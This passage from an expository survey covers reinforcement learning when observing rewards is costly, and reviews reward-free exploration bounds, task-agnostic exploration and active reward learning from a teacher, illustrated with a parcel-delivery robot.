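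They also compared this rule with one that always asks about the reward with the widest gap, using 20 random environments with 50 rewards each. By the end, the widest-gap rule had learned far more about the rewards, reducing the total width of the gaps to 16% of its original value, compared with 68% for the rule based on visit frequencies. But that rule's regret fell faster, and it reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average.

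### What changes when rewards have a price

Krueger and colleagues list three differences between this problem and ordinary reinforcement learning. One, already seen in the medical trial, is that an agent should try an arm that looks worse only if it queries the result. They state this for bandits, but it needs qualifying when the dynamics are unknown, because an agent that takes a worse-looking action without querying still sees where the action leads. That information alone may be worth the lost reward.

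When each query costs c, the agent can also skip the query and save c every time it recognises an unavoidable action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it gains nothing by recognising these actions, because it sees their rewards anyway.

The agent can learn about the dynamics without paying query costs, so it can learn about them and about the rewards at different times. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best agent will sometimes learn about the dynamics before the rewards. Whether learning a reward could change the agent's policy depends on how often each policy would collect that reward. An agent that doesn't yet know the dynamics may pay to learn a reward that turns out to be unavoidable, or one that no good policy ever collects.

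A small example shows when it is better to wait before querying. A robot delivers one parcel each morning for 20 mornings and can leave the depot by a left or a right door. It believes there is a 50% chance that both doors lead to the same reception desk and a 50% chance that they lead to different desks. Each desk is equally likely to be good, giving a reward of 1 per delivery, or bad, giving 0. A single query reveals which kind a desk is and subtracts 0.5 from the robot's total reward.

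On the first morning, the robot takes the left door and arrives at a desk. Querying right away would let it keep using this desk if it is good and try the right door if it is bad. But if both doors lead to this desk, the query is wasted, because the robot will deliver here every morning whatever the answer. Suppose instead that it takes the right door on the second morning without having queried. If it arrives at the same desk, it never needs to query. If it arrives at a different desk, it queries there, then stays with the second desk if it is good and goes back to the first if it is bad.

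Waiting saves the query half the time, which is worth 0.25 on average. It also delays the robot's first informed choice by one morning. If the desks differ, an informed choice earns 0.75 on average and an uninformed one 0.5, so the delay costs 0.25 with probability one half, or 0.125. Over the 20 mornings, the expected returns are:

| Plan | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the first desk | 11.875 | 12.275 |
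| Try both doors, then query if the desks differ | 12.000 | 12.200 |
| Never query | 10.000 | 10.000 |

The robot should try both doors first only if a query costs more than 0.25. Below that price, it loses less from wasted queries than from the delay. The same trade-off arises in larger environments, where the agent may have many more irrelevant rewards to rule out but also needs more steps to learn where its actions lead. Some algorithms explore the whole environment before their first query. If the agent can query only the action it is taking, it must also be able to return to the places it left unqueried, which takes more steps.

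### The long-Y and the chain

In their 2016 workshop paper, Krueger and colleagues tested several query rules in three small environments. The long-Y, which resembles Late Fork, has length 10 and a long shared stem that splits into two ends. Only the two end states are worth querying. The chain, also of length 10, has a reward only at its far end. The third is a 4 × 4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal. The agents ran for 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of either 1 or 10.

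The agents chose their actions by Thompson sampling and needed a separate rule for queries. One family of rules estimated the value of information (VOI) of each reward, meaning how much more the agent would earn per episode if it knew that reward exactly. The number of queries was then

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to query (k = 1 in the tests). With 1,000 episodes left, a VOI of 0.02 and c = 1, the agent queries the reward 20 times. At c = 10 it queries it twice. An unavoidable action has a VOI of zero, so the agent never queries it. The competing family of rules queried every action the same number of times, and chose that number by simulating how well the agent would do with different values.

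In the long-Y, the VOI rules did better, as expected, because they didn't query the shared stem. In the chain, the uniform rules did better, with similar results on the grid. The VOI rules earned more reward but spent too much on queries. They also made relatively few of their queries in the early episodes, when the agent has the most time left to benefit from an answer. At the higher query cost, not querying at all did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to the agent's initial beliefs, which were too optimistic about the rewards.

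They caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation. To keep the computation short, they based their estimates on one sampled environment at a time, and they chose the settings of the simpler baselines by hand. The results support not paying to learn the rewards of unavoidable actions, but because the agents knew the dynamics from the start, the experiments don't test whether an agent should learn the dynamics first.

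### A planner that doesn't know where its actions lead

In 2018, Schulze and Evans tested agents that had to learn the dynamics too. They used BAMCP++, the planner from the 40-patient trial. Before each decision, it runs simulations, each in a complete world, with dynamics and rewards, drawn from the agent's current beliefs. The simulations build a tree whose branches are sequences of actions, queries and observations, and the planner chooses which branch to follow with an optimistic rule similar to UCB1. (Optimism works here because the planner sees the outcome of every simulation without making a real query.) Where the tree ends, a simple learner plays out the remaining steps, using what the simulated queries have shown. The planner runs several playouts before extending a branch, because one unlucky playout can make a useful query look worthless. It then takes the action, with or without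 a query, that has the highest estimated return. With unlimited simulations, this would be the best decision given the agent's beliefs.

Schulze and Evans first tried the planner on a Late Fork with three states, two shared steps and c = 0.5, averaging over 50 runs. In one version they gave the agent all the transitions, and in the other they gave it the actions available in each state but not where they led. With more than about 17 episodes, the planner's return was close to that of the optimal policy. In a run of 20 episodes, it queried at the fork and not at the shared steps, as an ideal agent would. But even in the second version, they told the agent which actions were unavoidable. The test shows that the planner can use this information, but not that it would explore to find it.

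They then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler learners, one using the First-N rule and the other a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic. The main test used 25 random environments with five states, three actions and unknown dynamics. The remaining tests used larger forks. The number in each fork's name is its length, so Late Fork 4 is the example above, with four shared steps. The highest possible total on a fork equals the number of episodes.

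| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early Fork 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late Fork 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Late Fork 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
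| Early Fork 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 43.2 | 40.1 |
| Early Fork 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

On the random environments, BAMCP++ earned more than First-N without querying more, which suggests that it chose its queries better. However, it had the advantage that its initial beliefs matched the distribution from which Schulze and Evans drew the environments. Its lead of 4.5 points over First-N is also not very reliable, because the standard deviations of the returns were 8.8 for BAMCP++, 16 for First-N and 17 for the mind-changing heuristic. The mind-changing heuristic did worst, even though Schulze and Evans retuned it for each kind of task because it performed very poorly with a single setting. The other two kept the settings chosen on random environments.

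With 30 episodes, BAMCP++ did best on every fork. With 50 episodes, First-N did best on every fork, including the Late Forks, where it queried rewards that could not matter. Those queries cost little. On Late Fork 4, First-N earned 46.3 out of a possible 50, so it lost at most 3.7 to queries and mistakes together. Querying each of the six actions once costs 3, so it can hardly have queried them more than once each, and the four unnecessary queries cost only 2, however many episodes follow.

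The reversal is largest on Early Fork 5, where BAMCP++ scored 32.9 and First-N 42.9. Schulze and Evans attribute this to limited computation. With fifty episodes of five steps, the planner had to look up to 250 steps ahead, but it had the same 200,000 simulations per decision as on the much smaller tasks, so it was less likely to find the futures in which an early query leads to more reward. Early Fork also suits First-N well because there are no unavoidable actions to skip. The result is evidence against this planner with this computing budget, but only weak evidence about whether agents should be selective in general.

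All these environments are tiny. The largest fork has ten states, and the agents store a separate estimate for each combination of state and action, which is impossible in most practical problems. None of the tests isolates the effect of the order in which an agent learns the dynamics and the rewards. The agents in the random environments started without knowing either, but we can't tell from their total return whether they did well by learning the dynamics first.

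### Larger problems

No direct replication of the fork experiments seems to have appeared, but later work has extended the idea. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has only four moves, and only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask about only the apple and the corn instead of all four foods. The robot could avoid the cherry by standing still, but the cherry's rating is irrelevant because every policy still worth considering collects it.

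Their method works the same way on larger problems. It keeps a set of policies that might be optimal given the answers so far, picks the two whose difference in value is most uncertain, and makes the query that reveals most about this difference. One test environment, Junction, resembles the long-Y. It has 15 shared states followed by two branches of five states each, and the agent drifts back and forth at random along each branch. Every state in one branch gives a reward of 0.8. The best state in the other gives 0.91, but that branch averages only about 0.62, so a method that searches for the highest single reward would choose the wrong branch. Over 30 runs, Lindner and colleagues' method found better policies with fewer queries than its competitors, although its estimate of the whole reward function was usually worse.

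The advantage was larger in a simulated corridor where a swimming robot had to move to a goal and stop there. After 20 rated clips of behaviour, the method's regret was 2.4, compared with 11.8 when the clips were chosen at random and 13.3 when they were chosen to learn the whole reward function. The method took about 40 hours of computation instead of two or three. Lindner and colleagues assume that only queries need to be limited, not steps in the environment, so their method doesn't have to weigh a saved query against a morning of poor deliveries.

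All of these methods need a model of the dynamics, or at least simulated runs, to work out how often each policy collects each reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that visit counts might give an agent without a model some of the same information. But a high count alone is a poor reason to query a reward. In the long-Y, the agent passes through the shared states in every episode, so a rule that queries the most visited states first would start with the useless ones. The useful quantity is the difference in how often two policies visit a state.

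*Which Rewards Matter?* gives some evidence from stored data on which rewards are worth buying. In an environment with two rooms joined by a narrow passage, labelling half the states at random led to an average return of 0.7, while a rule that favoured frequently visited states reached only 0.2. The rule tended to miss the passage because the behaviour that produced the data had rarely gone through it. In a branching environment with random transitions, the visit-based rule did better, with 15.4 against 13.2 for random choice. The passage's reward can still affect the choice of policy even though every successful route uses the passage, because an agent can avoid it by staying in the first room.

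## Exploring a whole environment before any reward is named

Knowing the dynamics helps an agent tell which rewards are worth asking about, so it could explore its whole environment before asking about any. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how an agent should explore this way and how many episodes it needs.

Reward-free exploration has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and sees states and actions but no rewards. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function and must use only its stored data to compute a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. This has to work for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, even one chosen after studying the data to make the agent fail. An algorithm's efficiency is measured only by K, the number of exploration episodes it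 needs.

Jin and colleagues had in mind designers who rarely get a reward function right the first time. They write one, watch what the agent does and revise it. An ordinary learner may need fresh data after every revision. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds other examples, such as a robot arm that must learn dozens of tasks, or a clinical trial whose data researchers must later use to answer questions that nobody asked when it began.

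If the delivery robot learns from ratings of its deliveries, it soon stops using the courtyard, because the corridor is better. If its owner then wants it to check the locked gate as often as possible, the robot has hardly any data on how to get there, because it explored to earn a different reward.

### Every place becomes a goal

Choosing actions at random is not enough. Imagine a corridor of 20 steps where one action moves the robot forward and the other sends it back to the start. In an episode of 20 steps, a robot that picks at random reaches the end about once in a million attempts. Jin and colleagues instead have the agent aim for each place in turn:

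1. Pick a state s and a step h. Invent a reward function that gives 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on this invented reward for N₀ episodes, and keep all the policies it used.
3. In each of these policies, replace the action in s at step h with a random one, so that the data will include every action there.
4. Do the same for every other combination of state and step.
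5. For another N episodes, pick one of the stored policies at random, follow it and record the transitions.
6. Estimate each transition probability P(s′ | s, a) at each step by the fraction of recorded cases in which action a in state s led to s′.
7. When a reward function arrives, compute the best policy for the estimated dynamics.

Under the invented reward, a policy's value is the probability that it reaches s at step h. The learner maximises this value to find the policy most likely to do so.

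The delivery robot can be in only three situations: at the depot at step 1, and at the front door or the gate at step 2. Suppose it immediately finds the best route to each. For the front door this is the corridor, and for the gate it is the courtyard, which leads there on 20% of mornings. When the depot is the goal, every policy succeeds, so the robot picks an exit at random. If each situation is the goal on a third of mornings, the robot reaches the gate on 10% of all mornings.

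The learner in step 2 is EULER, an optimistic algorithm by Zanette and Brunskill. Optimism failed in the medical trial, where the agent had to pay for results, but here it has nothing to pay for. The agent invented the reward function, so it already knows every reward. Only the transitions are unknown, and it observes one at every step. If the robot wrongly expects the corridor to lead to the gate, it takes the corridor, ends up at the front door and lowers its estimate.

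Jin and colleagues chose EULER because it does well on goals that are hard to reach. After N₀ episodes, the average shortfall of its policies is at most on the order of

√(SAH × V* / N₀) + S²AH⁴ / N₀,

where V* is here the highest probability with which any policy reaches the goal. Suppose V* is 0.01. A shortfall of 0.01 would then be useless, because a policy that never got there would satisfy it. The agent needs a shortfall well below V*, and with this formula the number of episodes it needs grows as 1/V*, which is 100. Without V* under the square root, it would grow as 1/V*², which is 10,000.

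### States too rare to matter

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent cannot collect enough data about them, however well it plans. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their five-state example, the agent starts in s₀ and has two actions, which can move it to another state that it then never leaves. It can reach s₁ and s₃ fairly easily. It can reach s₂ only by taking the second action, with probability 10⁻⁶, and it can never reach s₄. With δ = 10⁻⁵, s₂ and s₄ are insignificant.

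The agent would need about 100 million episodes to see s₂ a hundred times. It can ignore s₂ with little loss, because even if it earned the maximum reward of 1 there at each of ten steps, s₂ would add at most 0.00001 to the value of a policy.

The agent can't ignore too many such states, because their contributions add up. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²). There are at most S × H combinations of state and step, a policy reaches each insignificant one with probability below δ, and each could affect at most H units of reward. The total is at most

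SH × δ × H = ε/2.

The exploration data provably cover every action in every significant state at every step. Even the best policy for reaching that state and taking that action at that step does so at most 2SAH times as often as the pair appears in the data at that step. The factor SAH arises because the algorithm gives each goal 1/(SH) of the episodes and each action 1/A of the visits to the goal. The remaining factor of 2 arises because EULER's policies reach the goal on average at least half as often as the best policy does.

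In the delivery example, 2SAH is 24. The actual ratio is at most 6, because only three of the six combinations of state and step can occur and the robot knew the best routes from the start.

Older methods can also cover an environment without rewards, but less efficiently. Jin and colleagues calculate that R-max, a classic optimistic algorithm, would need on the order of H¹¹S²A/ε³ episodes if all known rewards were set to zero. Searching for the policy that spreads its visits most evenly over the states requires a number of episodes that grows as S⁵.

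### From the data to a policy

The estimated dynamics only need to give nearly the right value for every policy under every reward function, so they can be inaccurate in places. Suppose the robot estimates that the courtyard leads to the gate on 22% of mornings instead of 20%. It then values "courtyard, then hand over" at 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.702 instead of 0.72. This mistake changes the value of any policy by at most 0.02, whatever ratings between 0 and 1 the owner chooses for the actions at the door and the gate.

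If the agent estimates every policy's value to within ε, the policy it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it may overestimate the chosen policy by ε and underestimate the best by ε. A planning method that is only accurate to within ε can add another ε to the loss. To keep the total loss within a given limit, the agent can set ε to a third of that limit.

Because the guarantee covers all reward functions at once, the designer can try one, look at the resulting behaviour and write another as often as necessary, using the same data each time.

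### How many episodes it takes

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs on the order of

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε

episodes. The first term is the cost of collecting the data in step 5. The second is the cost of learning the routes, since there are S × H goals and each takes N₀ episodes, a number proportional to S²AH⁴/δ.

The second term is larger than the first unless ε is below about 1/(S²H²), although Jin and colleagues call it "lower order" because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. With 100 states and 10 steps, that threshold is one millionth, while the total reward per episode can be as high as 10. At any accuracy a user is likely to want, most of the episodes in the bound therefore go to learning the routes.

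They also prove that any reward-free method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. If the agent knows in advance the single reward function it will face, and the dynamics are the same at every step, on the order of H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. Preparing for every possible reward therefore increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S.

### Where the extra factor S comes from

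The proof starts from an environment with only one state to learn about. The agent takes one action and lands in one of many end states, each almost equally likely.

Suppose there are 100 end states and the agent has tried an action 1,600 times. If it knows in advance that 50 particular end states earn 1 and the rest earn 0, it needs only the proportion of tries that ended in those 50. The standard error of that proportion is 0.0125.

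If nobody has named a reward yet, the agent has to estimate all 100 probabilities. It has seen each end state about 16 times, give or take 4, so a typical estimate is off by a quarter. For a reward function fixed beforehand, these errors mostly cancel, and the result is again accurate to about 0.0125. But one reward function gives 1 to the end states that came up too often by chance and 0 to the others. Under this function, the errors add up to about 0.1 instead of cancelling, and a guarantee for every reward function has to cover this one too.

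This worst-case error grows with the number of end states. With 200 end states, the agent would need 3,200 tries to keep the error at 0.1, whereas the error for a reward fixed in advance would depend only on the number of tries. With A actions, learning about this one state therefore takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes instead of A/ε². The factor of S comes from the number of states an action can lead to, while in most earlier lower bounds it comes from the number of states in which the agent has to choose.

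Jin and colleagues then combine both effects by placing many such states at the ends of a branching path that the agent already knows how to follow. A reward function can give 1 for passing through one of these states, so any good policy must go there, and the rest of the policy's reward can depend on the exact probabilities of what follows. Since the reward may be at any of these states, the agent must learn the probabilities at all of them, which takes S²A/ε² episodes. Finally, they let the agent keep earning reward in each end state for the rest of the episode. A small error in a probability can then reduce the total reward by up to H times as much, so the agent must estimate the probabilities H times more precisely, which takes H² times as many episodes.

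### Closing the gap in H

The first bounds left a wide gap between H⁵ and H². Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, narrowed it with an agent that has no list of goals. It keeps an upper bound E on its own error for each action in each state. At step h, this is

E(s, a) = (H − h) × √(2β/n) + the average of the largest E in the next state,

where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action at that step and β grows slowly with n. (E can't exceed H − h.) The first part is the error from the action's own transitions, and the second is the error from the places it leads to. The agent always takes the action with the largest E, and stops exploring when E at the start of the episode is at most ε/2.

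This takes on the order of (SAH⁴/ε²) × (ln(1/p) + S) episodes, where p is the allowed probability of failure. The agent also decides when it has enough data, while Jin and colleagues fix the length of each stage in advance. The method is close to one Fiechter proposed in 1994 for a single reward function.

A later algorithm by Ménard and colleagues (2021) reduced the bound to H³S²A/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no method can do better, up to logarithmic factors, when the dynamics may differ from step to step. The proof extends the branching environment by letting the agent wait at the start. The transition probabilities change with every step it waits, and a reward function can require it to leave at one particular step. The agent must therefore learn the probabilities separately for each step, which adds the missing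 factor of H.

### A reward that is fixed but hidden

The lower bounds above rely on a set of possible reward functions whose size is exponential in S. An agent that will have to pay to learn rewards usually faces an easier problem. For example, the delivery robot's owner has one set of preferences, which don't depend on what the robot recorded. Jin and colleagues left open whether the factor of S disappears when the reward function is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration.

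Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider M tasks, each with its own reward function. After exploration, the agent receives one noisy sample of each task's reward for every stored transition, rather than the reward functions themselves. Their method, UCBZero, finds good policies for all M tasks after on the order of ln(M) × H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

UCBZero is an optimistic learner that sets every reward to zero. It first gives each action in each state the highest possible value, H. After each visit, it moves that value towards the value of the next state plus a bonus, which shrinks as 1/√n with the number of visits n. With no rewards, the values gradually fall, and an action keeps a high value only if it leads to states the agent has seldom visited. UCBZero explores the whole environment in a single run, whereas Jin and colleagues run EULER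 separately for each of S × H goals.

These values also measure how much the agent still has to learn. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for each of the M tasks, a policy learned from the data falls short of the best policy by at most the value UCBZero assigns to the start of the episode. When M is not enormous, the number of episodes UCBZero needs has the same leading terms as the number needed by the corresponding algorithm that sees a single reward. They conclude that collecting reward along the way does not necessarily speed up learning, and is probably needed only to keep regret low.

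The number of tasks enters the bound only as a logarithm because the errors mostly cancel for any one reward function fixed in advance, and each additional function adds only a small chance that they don't. Preparing for all reward functions takes more data because there are so many of them. If each of the HSA rewards could take only m different values, there would be m^(HSA) reward functions, and the logarithm of that number is HSA × ln m, which adds another factor of S to the bound. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to show that UCBZero also works for arbitrary reward functions, as long as the agent receives them exactly, but with a weaker bound of H⁶S²A²/ε².

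*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removed the excess factor of H². The agent receives the full reward functions after exploration, and their number can be at most polynomial in S, A and H. For sufficiently small ε, it needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. If the dynamics may vary by step, the minimum is of the same order even for a single reward function that the agent knows from the beginning, so hiding the reward during exploration does not increase the order of the number of episodes needed.

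Their method first estimates how often each policy would take each action in each state, then chooses the mixture of policies that maximises the sum of the logarithms of these frequencies. The logarithm strongly penalises frequencies near zero, so the method adds a tiny constant to each frequency to keep unreachable states from dominating the sum. Under the best mixture, the delivery robot takes the courtyard on about 73% of mornings and chooses at random between the two actions at the door and at the gate. It reaches the gate on 14.5% of mornings, compared with 10% when each goal got an equal share.

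In the planning phase, the agent is pessimistic. It subtracts a penalty from the value of each action, with a larger penalty for actions it has less data on. Optimism would be dangerous because the agent can no longer try an action to check whether its estimated value is too high.

### The fine print in the bounds

The requirement that ε be "sufficiently small" is severe. Ridel and Cohen list an additional term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε for the method of Li and colleagues. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this term is larger than the main term unless ε is below about one 60-billionth.

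Ridel and Cohen reduce the bound to H⁴S²A/ε. Like UCBZero, their method explores in a single run. It gives each action an invented reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of visits so far and c is a constant here, so the reward falls with each visit. The average of all the policies from this run then collects the data. The table evaluates the bounds for the same 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. It omits constants and logarithms, so the entries are useful only for comparison.

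| Method | Rewards to prepare for | Episodes at ε = 0.1 | Episodes at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for one known reward | One, known in advance | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few, hidden | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Li and colleagues | A few, hidden | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ridel and Cohen | A few, hidden | 4 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Jin and colleagues | Any | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
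| Kaufmann and colleagues | Any | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ménard and colleagues | Any | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹³ |

At ε = 0.001, the 2026 method is within a factor of two of the minimum for a known reward. At ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible total, its bound is 100 times the minimum and no better than the best bound for arbitrary rewards. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge this gap at low accuracy. Nobody has shown that hiding a fixed reward must require much more exploration at that accuracy, so the gap may come from the analysis rather than the problem itself.

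All these numbers are far too large for a real robot. They are worst-case guarantees for an agent that treats each state as unrelated to the others, and Ridel and Cohen report no experiments.

### When states resemble each other

An agent with very many states has to generalise from one to another. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of these features. The agent uses its own uncertainty about an action as the invented reward. It needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states and actions.

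The assumption about the transitions is essential. If we assume only that action values under the best policy are linear in the features, reward-free exploration can take exponentially many episodes in the size of the problem, even in a deterministic environment. A polynomial number is enough in such an environment when the reward is visible, so features that suffice for learning one task may be inadequate for exploring in advance. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the two-phase approach to a more flexible family of functions.

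Other work spreads the exploration over several cooperating agents. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) notes that the original algorithm doesn't suit this setting, because guarantees like EULER's require each episode to build on the one before.

### Is learning the rewards the easy part?

Jin and colleagues hide the rewards during exploration, but they say that learning them is "typically not the statistical barrier" in reinforcement learning. An agent that explores properly has to take every action in every significant state many times, and those visits are enough to learn the rewards too.

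Zhang and colleagues challenge this remark when there are many tasks, though it still holds for one or a few. A single reward table is smaller than the dynamics table, but M tasks have M reward tables. They prove that the factor ln M is unavoidable if the agent sees only noisy samples of the rewards. For example, an average of 100 ratings has at most a 5% chance of being more than 0.12 too low. If 1,000 owners with different tastes all rate the same 100 deliveries, we can expect up to 50 of their averages to be that far off. To be 95% sure that none of them is, the robot needs about 330 deliveries.

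Both arguments, however, are about the number of episodes, and both assume that seeing a visit's reward is free. Suppose the delivery robot explores for 1,000 mornings, using the mixture that takes the courtyard 73% of the time, and stores 2,000 actions. At c = 0.1, having the owner rate all of them would take no additional mornings but would cost 200. The best policy would have earned 900 over the same period. The robot doesn't need to buy every rating, and 50 for each of its six actions would cost 30.

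The framework also doesn't count the reward the robot gives up while exploring. With this mixture it earns about 0.56 per morning instead of 0.9, because it sometimes ends up at the gate and leaves half of the other parcels on the mat. Over 1,000 mornings it loses about 344. This doesn't matter if the robot explores in a simulator or with empty boxes. If the parcels are real, the loss counts as regret, and buying fewer ratings afterwards doesn't reduce it.

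## Exploring first and buying rewards afterwards: what can be proved

After reward-free exploration, an agent can predict where its actions lead, but it must still buy enough ratings to learn what its owner wants.

### The price of a reward table

An environment with S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps per episode has a reward table of 400 entries if the reward doesn't depend on the step. If the owner always gives the same rating to the same action in the same state, the agent needs one query for each entry it can reach. At c = 0.1 per query, the whole table costs at most 40.

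A person's ratings usually vary, so the agent has to average several. Suppose it wants all 400 averages to be within η of the true rewards, with 95% probability. For ratings between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n = ln(2 × 400 / 0.05) / (2η²) ≈ 4.84 / η²

ratings per entry. An error of η in every reward changes a policy's value by at most 10η, so even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, the agent may choose a policy that is 20η worse than the best. To keep this shortfall below ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible total, it needs η = 0.05. That takes about 1,940 ratings per entry, or 775,000 in all, at a cost of 77,500. For ε = 0.1, it takes 77 million.

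This count is crude because it is based on learning rewards to the same accuracy everywhere. An agent that chooses its queries to find a good policy, as Lindner and colleagues recommend, can need far fewer queries.

The agent also needs fewer ratings if the rewards of different states have something in common. Suppose the rating depends on five known features of a delivery, such as whether a person received the parcel and whether it stayed dry, and each feature adds a fixed but unknown amount. With exact ratings, five well-chosen queries determine these five amounts and therefore all 400 rewards. With noisy ratings, the best choice of queries gives the same guarantee as before with about 5 × 1,940 = 9,700 ratings instead of 775,000. (If the owner also cares about something that the features leave out, no number of ratings will correct the error.)

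Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many ratings, with or without features. Under one further assumption about the person who answers, the number of ratings needed does not depend on the accuracy.

### Asking about a few stored actions

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, combine reward-free exploration with active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. Active learning alone isn't enough here, because the most informative state-action pairs may be hard to reach. The agent therefore collects a pool of pairs before it asks about any of them:

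1. Explore for K episodes with all rewards set to zero, favouring actions with uncertain consequences, and store every state-action pair visited.
2. For each step of the episode, choose a list of informative pairs from those stored at that step.
3. Send the lists to a teacher, who answers "good" or "bad" for each item.
4. Fit a function to the answers that estimates how likely the teacher is to call each pair good. Set the reward to 1 where this probability exceeds 1/2 and to 0 elsewhere.
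5. Compute a policy from the stored transitions and these rewards, without any new episodes.

The second step starts from a set of candidate functions, each of which describes one way the teacher might answer. The agent looks for the pair z with the largest value of

b(z) = the largest possible |f(z) − f′(z)|,

where f and f′ are any two candidates that nearly agree on the items already on the list. It adds this pair and repeats the search until the list is long enough.

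If the pairs have nothing in common, b(z) shrinks as 1/√n with the number n of times z is on the list, so the agent always picks the pair it has listed least often. If a pool contained 10,000 handovers at the front door and 30 cases of waiting at the gate, random selection would almost always pick a handover, but with this rule the agent asks about both equally often.

If the pairs share features, the agent can also infer some answers. Suppose handing over the parcel and keeping it dry each raise the probability of "good" by a fixed amount. After enough questions about handing over a dry parcel, leaving a dry one on the mat and leaving a wet one on the mat, the agent can predict the answer for handing over a wet parcel.

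The agent can compute b(z) without seeing any answers, so it can send the teacher all its questions in one batch. The agent then plans optimistically, although it can no longer test its guesses. This is safe because the exploration phase has already limited how much optimism can inflate the value of any policy.

### Why the accuracy drops out of the count

Kong and Yang prove that this method needs on the order of

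H × dim_R² / Δ²

queries, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy within ε of the best. They usually treat Δ as a constant and write the bound as H × dim_R².

dim_R measures how complicated the teacher's pattern of answers can be, and is the larger of two dimensions. The Kolmogorov dimension describes how quickly the number of candidates needed to approximate all the others grows as the approximation gets finer. The eluder dimension describes how long the answers can remain unpredictable. It comes from the longest list of pairs in which, for every pair, two candidates can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still clearly disagree on that one. With d features that combine linearly, dim_R is at most proportional to d. For an unstructured table, it is S × A.

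Δ comes from the assumption about the teacher. For every state-action pair, the probability that the teacher answers "good" must differ from 1/2 by more than Δ. If the teacher is right at least 80% of the time about every pair, Δ is 0.3.

This assumption removes ε because the reward can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher calls an action good with probability 0.85. Once the agent has estimated this probability to within 0.3, its estimate is above 1/2, so it sets the reward to exactly 1. More answers would improve the estimate but wouldn't change the reward. With high probability, all the rewards in the pool are then correct, so they add nothing to the policy's shortfall, however small ε is.

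For H = 10, five features and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives about 2,800 queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. Without any structure, it gives 18 million. In that case, a simple majority vote needs only 63 answers for each of the 4,000 combinations of state, action and step, or 252,000 in all, to get every reward right with 95% probability. The square in dim_R² therefore isn't necessary for an unstructured table, and may come from the proof's generality.

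For comparison, Kong and Yang say that standard reinforcement learning needs at least on the order of

max(dim_R, dim_P)² / ε²

queries, where dim_P measures the complexity of the dynamics. With dim_R = 5, dim_P = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is a million queries, and with ε = 0.01 it is a hundred million. Their own bound stays at about 2,800 in both cases. But the standard figure is for methods that see a reward at every step and don't assume a margin Δ. An agent that asked while exploring could use the margin too, so the comparison doesn't show that the saving comes from the order of exploring and asking.

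The length of the exploration phase still depends on ε. In a tabular environment, the phase takes on the order of H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes, which is about 800 million for the environment above with ε = 0.1.

### When the teacher is unsure

The margin assumption fails if the teacher is nearly undecided about even one pair. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that in ordinary classification, too, the number of labels can be independent of ε if the eluder dimension is bounded. But it also warns that an example on which people split evenly is a problem for a learner that requests a label whenever it is unsure, because more labels never settle such an example.

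Kong and Yang also consider a weaker assumption, which allows pairs close to 1/2 as long as no policy reaches them often. The probability that a policy reaches a pair within t of 1/2 must be less than a constant times t^α, for some α between 0 and 1. Their bound on queries then depends on S, A and ε again. Even in the best case, α = 1, it grows as 1/ε⁴, faster than the 1/ε² of the standard methods.

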